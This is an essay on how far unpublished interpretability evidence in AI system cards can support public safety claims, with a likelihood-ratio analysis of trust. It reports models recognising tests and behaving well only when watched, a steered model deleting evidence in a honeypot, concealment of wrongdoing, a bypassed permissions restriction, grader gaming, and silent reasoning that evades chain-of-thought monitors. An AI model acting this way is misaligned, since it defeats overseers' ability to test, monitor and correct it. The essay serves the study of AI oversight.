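# Whether unpublished interpretability evidence can support public claims about AI safety

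## Interpretability evidence, safety claims and the people asked to believe them

Interpretability is the study of the numbers an AI model computes as it turns a question into an answer, and of what those numbers represent. AI companies now cite its findings in public statements about safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, states that the model sometimes recognised that it was in a safety test without writing that it had. The evidence came mainly from an "activation verbalizer", a second model that translates the first one's internal numbers into English. Readers did not have the verbalizer, and Anthropic deferred explaining how it had trained the tool to "forthcoming work". Most readers could not use Mythos Preview either, because Anthropic had limited it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

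The claim matters because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model puts it into words. The claim rests on interpretability evidence, which is drawn from a model's internal activity or weights and not from its outputs alone. Regulators, auditors, journalists and citizens have to decide how far to believe such a claim, usually without being able to repeat the measurement. Anthropic made another claim of this kind in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, where it wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware of transgressing when it takes certain reckless actions.

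### How researchers read a model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, while activations are numbers the model computes afresh for each input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as rich in information but opaque to humans as raw numbers. Examining them requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, activations or gradients (which measure how a small internal change would alter the output).

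The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property in activations. To make one for evaluation awareness, Anthropic used pairs of prompts that described the same situation, with an explicit statement such as "this is a test" in only one prompt of each pair. It averaged the activations separately for the prompts with and without the statement, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a new activation that points strongly along it gets a high score for test awareness. Anthropic found this probe noisy, and its scores agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions.

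In steering, researchers add a direction of this kind to the model's activations while it is running, or suppress it, and watch whether behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour in its automated audits rose moderately. Anthropic also steered with unrelated directions as a control, in case any interference would have had the same effect. Steering gives some reason to think that a pattern affects what the model does, while a probe shows only that the pattern goes along with a property.

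A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of components, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. For instance, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" became active during training while Mythos Preview searched a file system for its task's scoring criteria.

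The verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It describes an activation in text, and the other half rebuilds the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that ordinary English replaces the dictionary, so there are no components to label later. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user pressed Mythos Preview to help buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of proliferation, while the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". These descriptions are easy to read, which is both convenient and hazardous. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer may invent details, and it relies on concepts that recur, especially across several tokens.

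### From a reading to a safety claim

The public mostly sees such readings in system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe tests and results. Anthropic releases one with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A risk report gives a developer's assessment of the danger its models pose, with supporting arguments, and often has a private version and a redacted public one.

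A safety case is more formal. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case usually has three parts: a claim that is either true or false, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

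Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out the company's case on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as a series of numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. This is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some property, and it rests partly on the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model's conduct. Among the limitations Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more prevalent than the company believes. A reading of activations used to check for such awareness can therefore sit several steps below the claim that a newspaper would quote. If that reading is wrong, the tests that depend on it are weaker evidence than they seem, and someone who sees only the top-level claim would not know this.

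### What "unpublished" can mean

A developer can publish part of its interpretability evidence and withhold the rest. A reading has at least five parts that can be released separately: the result, the description of the method, the code and trained tools, the prompts and data, and the model itself. Most of the tools are themselves products of training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all need a dictionary or labelled examples. A developer can therefore describe its probe in full without releasing it.

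Audiences also differ in how much of the evidence they can see. The developer's own decision-makers can in principle see everything, though an executive deciding on a release will often depend on a summary from the research staff. A reviewer under confidentiality sees what a contract allows, a regulator sees what a law or an agreement allows, and the public sees what the developer chooses to publish. In the table below, the last column records what happened with the test-awareness reading of Mythos Preview. The reviewer and regulator columns show what access is possible, not what any reviewer or regulator received.

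| Part of the evidence | Developer's decision-makers | Reviewer under confidentiality | Regulator | Public (Mythos Preview reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | All runs, if they ask | Unredacted, if the contract allows | Public version, or a fuller one under a law or agreement | Rates, charts and selected examples |
| Description of the method | Complete | Complete, possibly before publication | Complete, if it has the power to ask | A short paragraph in April 2026; a paper in May |
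| Code and trained tools | Complete | Use on the developer's machines | Use requires technical staff as well as legal power | Training code, and trained tools for open models only |
| Prompts and data | Complete | Reading on site, or a sample | A sample or the full set, on request | Excerpts |
| Model | White-box access | Anything from outputs only to white-box access | Testing before release, by agreement | No general access |

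The result became public in April, but the method did not until 7 May, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published it with training code and trained NLAs for popular open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Outsiders could then test whether the technique works in general, but they still could not test whether it had worked on Mythos Preview, because that requires the model and the verbalizer Anthropic had trained for it.

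Sometimes the result itself is missing. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 only partly discloses its results on test awareness and gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Publishing the method would not fill that gap. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released the code and trained tools for a technique that reads out concepts from a model's middle layers, along with a demonstration that anyone can try on an open model. Both this technique and the Mythos Preview reading come from work at Anthropic, so readers can infer little from a company's name about how much of a finding is open to checking.

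Each missing part leaves a different doubt. Without the prompts, an outsider cannot tell whether a probe detects the concept of a test or only phrases that tests tend to share. Without a description of the method, it is hard to tell what a reported percentage is a percentage of. Without the model, nobody outside can repeat the measurement, however good the paper is.

Confidential access also varies widely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed much more limited access for the single question of how much sequential computation a model's design permits without readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the companies' figures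 without seeing the designs, and interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough to do this. Although the two arrangements would not justify the same confidence, both would count as confidential review, in which an outside party examines unpublished evidence and may publish its conclusions but not everything it saw.

A claim can spread widely without any such review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. The institute uses this figure to argue that control of AI should not depend chiefly on testing before release. In its detailed account, Anthropic counts conversation branches rather than transcripts, and reports no unstated awareness of being tested in 71.3%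 of them. The institute attributes the figure properly, and its policy argument may well be right, but a number that only Anthropic could produce had become a premise in a public debate about regulation.

### The decline of written reasoning as evidence

Outsiders could worry less about this while models did most of their hard thinking in writing. A reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Reading it requires neither white-box access nor a trained tool. In July 2025, researchers from several developers and institutes, including Bowen Baker, Rohin Shah and Vlad Mikulik, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gave AI safety a unique opportunity. They added that reading the chain of thought misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

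For a while, the evidence was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models cannot easily shape their written reasoning, so they cannot easily hide things from someone who reads it. Then in May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, described how the foundations of oversight might erode. The report drew on interviews with 25 experts and listed written reasoning and model internals among five sources of evidence used in oversight.

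By December the institute had measurements, and it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

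One of the institute's tests uses mathematics problems to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes. When a model has to write down its steps to work something out, a monitor can find them in the text. But a model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing could also do a good deal of planning that leaves no written trace.

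The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they omit things in ordinary use. Written reasoning is still worth reading, but it has become a less complete record.

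There is some reason to expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces it to ordinary ways of improving models. Models get better at reasoning silently as they get better at predicting text in their first phase of training, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. It also describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

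Developers can still watch what a model does, and OpenAI names actions and activations as the other places to look. But actions often leave the motive unclear, and many safety claims are about motive. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. This is awkward for outsiders, because a journalist can read a transcript but can't interpret activations without the right tools, and a closed model's activations stay on the developer's computers unless the developer shares them.

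People who have to judge such claims tend to take one of three positions. Some think an interpretability finding counts as evidence for outsiders only if enough of the method and materials is public for others to check it. Others think the materials can stay private if a trusted outside party examines them in confidence and reports its conclusions. A third group is willing to rely on the developer's own account, because they think the developer knows its model best and has a reputation to lose.

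## How much weight a report can bear when nobody outside can check it

It may be reasonable to rely on a developer's own account for one claim and rash to rely on it for another in the same document. One sound observation can establish a presence claim, such as that the model represents that it is being tested. A causal claim, such as that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour, requires an intervention and a comparison. An absence claim, such as that the model has no hidden objective, is the hardest to support, because the search has to be good enough that it would have found the objective.

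### What kind of claim is it?

In a December 2025 post, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code, for example, the team wants to find out whether the model was scheming or confused, not to prove that it never schemes. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but poor at giving complete or precise results. Such results can still support a claim that something is present in a model, but not a claim that it is absent, because that would require a complete search.

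Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had made the same point earlier that year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He was fairly hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but thought that failing to find any would be little evidence of its absence. He asked how researchers would know they hadn't missed it, and whether they would first have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One commenter replied that if you understood 99.9%, you could run only that part. Another agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it dealt with.

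Causal claims can also be hard for outsiders to check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This looks like good evidence that the 0% was misleading, though a footnote points out that the direction might have contained some concept related to misalignment, in which case the steering caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check. Steering with unrelated directions, the control Anthropic later used on Mythos Preview, would not rule it out, because those directions would lack the suspect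 concept. Checking would require examining the original direction, which outsiders don't have.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a related distinction between decomposable claims and latent absence claims. A decomposable claim can be broken into parts that can be checked by testing a model's outputs, for example that its error rates for two groups of people differ by no more than a stated amount. A latent absence claim is a claim that the model lacks some property that may not show in its outputs. They argue that output tests cannot establish this, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. They think latent absence claims need evidence from the model's internals, but they say interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify them on its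 own.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the step from the evidence to the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but people routinely treat it as better grounded than it is. By this definition, a safety claim that rests on unpublished interpretability work on a closed model is fragile however careful the work was, because nobody independent can repeat it. Publishing everything would let others repeat the work, but the step from evidence to claim could still be unsound. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their own proposal runs this risk. A probe might give the same result every time while measuring something that has no bearing on the model's safety, which they call "mechanistic fragile assurance".

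### What a clean report is worth

Fragility is a yes-or-no matter, and a reader who has to decide how far to believe a report needs something more like a quantity. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Suppose a probe catches 95% of models that have a hidden objective and raises a false alarm on 1% of models that don't. (Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at that false-alarm rate.) A clean reading then comes up 99% of the time if there is no objective and 5% of the time if there is one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the reading should move a belief:

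0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8

Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the objective exists would put the odds at 9 to 1 against it. Multiplying by 19.8 gives odds of about 178 to 1 against, or a 0.6% chance.

That is the right calculation for a person who watched the measurement. An outsider has only a report of it. Let t be reporting reliability, the reader's probability that the developer made the reading soundly and would also have reported a bad result. Assume that otherwise, with probability 1 − t, a reassuring report appears whatever the truth. The ratio becomes:

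(0.99t + 1 − t) / (0.05t + 1 − t)

The table shows this for a reader who starts at 10%. The last two columns are for a perfect probe.

| Reporting reliability (t) | Ratio, 95% probe | Chance the objective exists | Ratio, perfect probe | Chance the objective exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 0.6% | No limit | 0% |
| 0.99 | 16.6 | 0.7% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 1.6% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.5% | 2 | 5.3% |

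Since t covers both soundness and candour, a reader who gives the developer a 95% chance of each, and treats them as independent, would set t at about 0.9. That isn't an especially cynical value, but it still reduces the report's evidential weight by about two-thirds.

The figures for the perfect probe follow from the same formula. A probe that never misses and never raises a false alarm turns the 0.99 into 1 and the 0.05 into 0. The top of the fraction is then t + 1 − t, which equals 1, and the bottom is 1 − t. However good the instrument, the ratio cannot go above:

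1 / (1 − t)

So for a reader at t = 0.9, perfecting the probe lowers the remaining chance from 1.6% to 1.1%, while keeping the old probe and raising t to 0.99 lowers it to 0.7%. Past a point, an outsider gains little from better tools compared with better checking. The developer's own staff can see the measurement, so they get the full benefit of a better probe. An insider and an outsider could therefore read the same system card and disagree about it in good faith.

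The numerator is close to 1 whatever t is, so the fraction depends almost entirely on the denominator, which is the chance of seeing this same report if the objective does exist. A reader can ask whether the developer would have published something different if this model had a hidden objective. Even a reader who thinks well of the company could answer "probably not", either because its tools might have missed the objective or because such bad news would have given it a strong motive to stay silent. The formula uses the same t for both cases, which favors the developer if the pressure to withhold news grows as the news gets worse.

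### Admissions and reassurances

The same assumptions give a very different result for bad news. An alarming report appears only if the developer measures soundly and reports candidly, so its probability is 0.95t if the objective exists and 0.01t if it doesn't. The t cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 95 for any reader who trusts the developer at all. The reader who initially gave the objective a 10% chance of existing now gives it 91%.

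Lawyers have long given extra weight to statements that people make against their own interest, because people have little reason to invent them. Anthropic made such a statement when it reported that misaligned behaviour rose when it suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, a finding that cast doubt on the company's own tests. A reader who distrusts Anthropic's motives has little reason to suspect it of dishonesty about that finding, though they might still question the method.

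The cancellation depends on unsound work always producing good news, but a badly built probe can also raise false alarms. It can also be hard to tell where a company's interest lies. If a model is clever enough to see through its tests, that is bad news about safety, but some customers and investors will take it as evidence of the model's ability. A developer might also admit a minor problem so that readers will believe a more important reassurance a few pages later, so a reader should ask how much the admission hurt the developer.

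An honest admission could also fail to persuade anyone. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals alone would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Another thought some readings would be persuasive, such as one showing a model representing complex bioengineering concepts while writing a cake recipe.

A developer can lower t without lying when it publishes a reassuring result. Suppose the objective exists and a team tries five probes, each with an independent 5% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the team publishes a clean result and readers never hear of the other four probes, the true ratio is about 4.4 instead of 19.8, the same as if t were 0.82. With ten probes, it is 2.5. This can happen unintentionally, because researchers drop probes that look noisy, and a probe that raises an alarm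 about a model everyone believes is fine will look noisy. It therefore helps to know how many readings the team took and whether it chose in advance which one to report.

Omissions can be informative for the same reason. If a developer has reported a measurement for several models in a row and then leaves it out, readers have reason to wonder what the result was, although companies also drop measurements for mundane reasons.

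### A test score may not carry over to the next model

The 95% in the illustration was made up. In practice, researchers measure such figures on a test set. They often summarise a probe's performance as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen guilty example higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few deceptive runs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure, such as returning a purchase, and had a language model judge whether their reports to the user were honest. They then replayed runs by Gemini agents through a different, open model and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive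 runs (18.9%), while at 5% it caught them all. At the stricter setting, even for a reader who trusted the developer completely, a clean reading would be at best about 1.2 times as likely from an honest run as from a deceptive one. The sample is small, and a probe on the agent's own activations might do better. Still, an outsider needs to know the catch rate at a given false-positive rate, which a developer leaves out by publishing only the AUROC.

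Updating a model can also change a probe's false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took probes that detect harmful prompts, fixed their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and swapped in updated versions of the underlying models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The highest rate was 15.12%, yet the AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Such a rise weakens admissions more than reassurances. With false alarms at 15%, a clean reading in the illustration keeps most of its weight, but the ratio for an alarm falls from 95 to about 6.

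Other updates damage the ranking itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of safety probe on two small open models. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the combinations Duan tried, depending on the technique, whereas quantization (storing the weights with less precision) did so in only about 1–3%. The information was usually still in the activations, but it had shifted. Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes made for a base model can also still work after distillation, in which developers train the model on reasoning written by a stronger one. So developers can often avoid or fix the problem if they look for it, but someone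 who reads only that a company "applied its deception probe" can't tell whether the company looked.

Deception is harder for probes to detect when training has rewarded it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 outside their original domain after reinforcement learning, although the training had never targeted the probes. That average is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, though results varied widely between models. The paper also describes two probes that an outsider could not have told apart by their scores on held-out examples of one kind, because both were perfect. On the same trials of another kind, they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

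*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier lie detectors, which often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Those are the lies for which people would most want to examine the model's internals.

There may be no proper test set for a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something, and that nobody has enough of them. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be acting on reflex, without a plan, like an opossum playing dead. A model in a fictional scenario may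 only be playing the liar it thinks the prompt asks for. Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. A probe that catches 95% of such examples might do better or worse on real strategic deception. In the comments on his own post, Nanda wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence about unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

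The earlier conclusion that better tools do little for outsiders therefore holds only when the tool is already good. If the probe really catches 60% of cases, the ratio at t = 0.9 is 2.2, far below the ceiling of 10, so a better probe would help outsiders a great deal.

### What should raise a reader's trust

Since t covers both soundness and candour, it helps to ask which one a safeguard improves. A published method mostly helps with soundness, because outsiders can try it on open models and find its faults. They can't learn from it whether the developer would have published a bad result. A track record is good evidence of candour if it includes bad news, but rather weak evidence if every report so far has been reassuring. Penalties for lying also make candour more likely, but they don't prevent honest mistakes.

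A second reading helps less when the same developer does it than when a separate team does. Two independent clean readings by one developer at t = 0.9 have a combined ratio of 9.6. If the developer is unreliable, it is unreliable both times, so the ceiling of 10 still applies. If a wholly separate team takes the second reading, and the reader gives that team 0.9 as well, the combined ratio is 6.8 × 6.8, or about 47, and the remaining chance of a hidden objective falls to 0.2%.

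A review by an outsider who sees only the runs that the developer selected deserves more weight than no outside review, but less than a review with full access. Its weight also depends heavily on whether the reviewer can publish a bad verdict. Seth and Sankarapu want independent verifiers to publish failed reproductions as well as successful ones. If reviewers can publish only good verdicts, their reports suffer from the same selection as the developer's.

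It is fair to ask why AI developers should have to meet a higher standard when people already trust a great deal that they can't check. Most patients who take a new medicine have never seen the trial data, and neither have their doctors. Most people accept this because the regulator has seen the data in full.

The objection counts against the view that only public evidence can persuade outsiders. But patients rely on more than the manufacturer's word. The company has usually registered the trial and stated what it would measure before it had any results, which makes selective reporting harder. The regulator's staff can reanalyse the data and inspect the trial sites, and a company that lies to them risks prosecution. These safeguards all raise t. A system card that no outsider has reviewed has few of them, so the comparison supports using a strong confidential reviewer more than it supports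 taking the developer's word.

Even a reviewer with full access would have a harder job than a drug regulator. Drug trials count events such as deaths and strokes, which any doctor can recognise. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet recognise strategic deception with any confidence. Seth and Sankarapu add that aircraft and medical devices fail in comparatively well-understood ways, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. AI products also change more after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, the case for safety is largely settled from the time engineers validate a design until the design changes. An AI application may depend on a model that another company updates without notice, and people may be using a new version before a reviewer has finished with the old one.

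## Reading the interpretability findings in system cards

Each system card describes one version of a model, and Anthropic's methods have changed between cards, so its findings are easiest to follow in chronological order. They begin with the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic audited that model's internals before release and knew of no earlier audit of this kind on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

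### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests of misalignment, but it often said it was being tested. Models seldom do anything harmful after saying this, so the good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Discarding the runs with such remarks and scoring the rest works only if a model always mentions a test when it notices one. The researchers wanted to find out whether Sonnet 4.5 sometimes noticed without saying so, and what it would do if it didn't notice.

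The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They used it to compare the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several features, including ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", had become much more active on tests of misalignment. On one set of tests, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks.

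Next they chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. They suppressed these directions and ran the tests again. Some tests were honeypots, made-up situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

| Test | Unsteered runs with a remark about testing | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, with a direction suppressed |
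|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot result is the best supported. When the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength, the model took no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't seem enough to explain the rise in such actions. In one honeypot, the model played a company's assistant that had been sharing the company's techniques with students, and it learned that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log entry. Normally it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the testing directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

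The sabotage result is much weaker because it is based on one or a few misaligned runs out of 50 with steering, compared with none without it. If there were three such runs and steering made no difference, all three would still fall in the steered group about one time in eight.

Anthropic also repeated its automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour over many turns. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning people downstream. Without steering, it called the scenario a test and declined to take part. When Anthropic suppressed "fake or suspicious content", it kept production at the maximum and described the health effects as a manageable trade-off. Most of the new misbehaviour was compliance of this kind, with little sign of the model pursuing its own aims. No steering setting made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse overall than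 the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Without steering, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved about 11% of the time on the honeypots.

The 8–9% figure comes from the steering direction that had the most effect, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect they could without turning the output into gibberish. This is a sensible way to look for misbehavior, but it doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. The card also acknowledges that a direction for testing might be mixed up with one for ethics, although its prompt pairs mention neither good nor bad conduct.

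The researchers then checked whether, without steering, the features were still related to misbehaviour. They used 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot because the finished model remarked on the tests too often, leaving too few responses without such remarks. Among the snapshot's responses that didn't mention the tests, feature activity predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Test awareness therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference in behaviour between runs.

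In one sentence of the card, Anthropic comes closer to claiming that something is absent. It reports no evidence that the model engages in sophisticated strategic deception, based partly on finding no feature for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training. This search would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in both snapshots. Anthropic describes these experiments as "far from airtight".

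The Sonnet 4.5 system card gave readers the exact wording of the prompt pairs, the labels and identification numbers of the features, and excerpts from transcripts. Readers could use the prompt pairs to try the same experiment on an open model. But a feature number such as 462980 is useless without the autoencoder, and customers could see only Sonnet 4.5's outputs.

The release of Sonnet 4.5 did not depend on the interpretability findings. Anthropic released the model under a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, which it chose by testing for dangerous capabilities. It also made a wider judgement, based on the whole body of tests, that the model was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. The interpretability work mainly made the behavioural scores look somewhat less impressive.

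### Awareness that the models kept out of their text

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, test awareness was hindering outside testers too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, said that test awareness affected the ability to establish or refute the model's alignment. An outside tester that sees only outputs can report this problem but has no good way around it, because it can't suppress the model's awareness and repeat the test.

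In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 29% for the model's unstated awareness of being tested, and this figure circulated in the public debate. It depends on both the model and the tests. The same model would probably have scored lower on more realistic tests and higher on cruder ones, so the figure can be used to compare two models only if they took the same tests.

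Anthropic also devoted part of the card to the model covering up wrongdoing. One case involved a way around a permissions restriction, and the other involved access to the correct answer to a task. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic looked through training transcripts for signs that the model knew it was being graded but didn't say so, and it used emotion probes in assessing the model's welfare. Cases like these are good evidence that a behavior can occur, but they don't show how often it occurs, because researchers looking for examples of concealment tend to publish the clearest ones.

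The most important claim appeared in a separate document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April like the card. The update drew on patterns of use, experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and abilities such as keeping secrets. Redwood Research quotes its conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", which is about as strong as a claim of absence can be. The conclusion relies on the argument that the assessment would probably have caught any coherent misalignment in the model.

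Unstated test awareness bears directly on that argument. The suppression experiments partly address the problem by showing how the model behaves with some of that awareness removed, but nobody knows how much they remove. Redwood's post offers a different reassurance, that assessments like this one aren't yet critical because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, the verdict on Mythos Preview could still be right even if the interpretability findings were misread, but this would be less likely for more capable models.

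Anthropic redacted some passages from the public version of the risk assessment. It made them available to an internal team that stress-tests its arguments and to technical employees generally, and promised them to some external reviewers. It planned to ask all these people whether the redactions were appropriate. A reviewer could agree that a redaction was appropriate without checking the measurement behind the redacted passage.

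The card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. Anthropic reported that in about 0.1% of training episodes the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The verbalizer's output suggested that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled, and that it was exploiting this awareness in about 0.5%.

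According to an outside critique of the card, comparing 0.5% with 0.1% is fairer than comparing 5% with 0.1%, because being aware of a grader is not the same as gaming one. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that the model hides nearly all of its scheming. Even the fairer comparison is rough, since the 0.5% varies with the prompt and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. On the critique's account, either the verbalizer is right and written reasoning misses most of the exploitation, or the verbalizer is wrong and the tool meant to make up for gaps in written reasoning is itself unreliable. A milder possibility is that the awareness is real but mostly harmless. Readers can't tell from the card which of these explanations is correct.

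The same critique covered the steering experiments on Opus 4.8. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness, cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception and important omissions all increased moderately. As a control, Anthropic also suppressed meaningless directions, and one of these reduced the model's remarks about testing roughly as much as the test-awareness directions did. This left some doubt about whether the experiment had removed test awareness or simply disturbed the model. The control had supported the finding for Sonnet 4.5, where the random directions had a clearly weaker effect.

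Another objection concerned the use of Claude Opus 4.7, the previous model in the same family, as a judge. It summarised the training transcripts, served in a modified form as one of the two investigators in the audits, and scored the model on how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.7 gives higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, but two models from the same training process could share a blind spot that a test for favouritism wouldn't detect.

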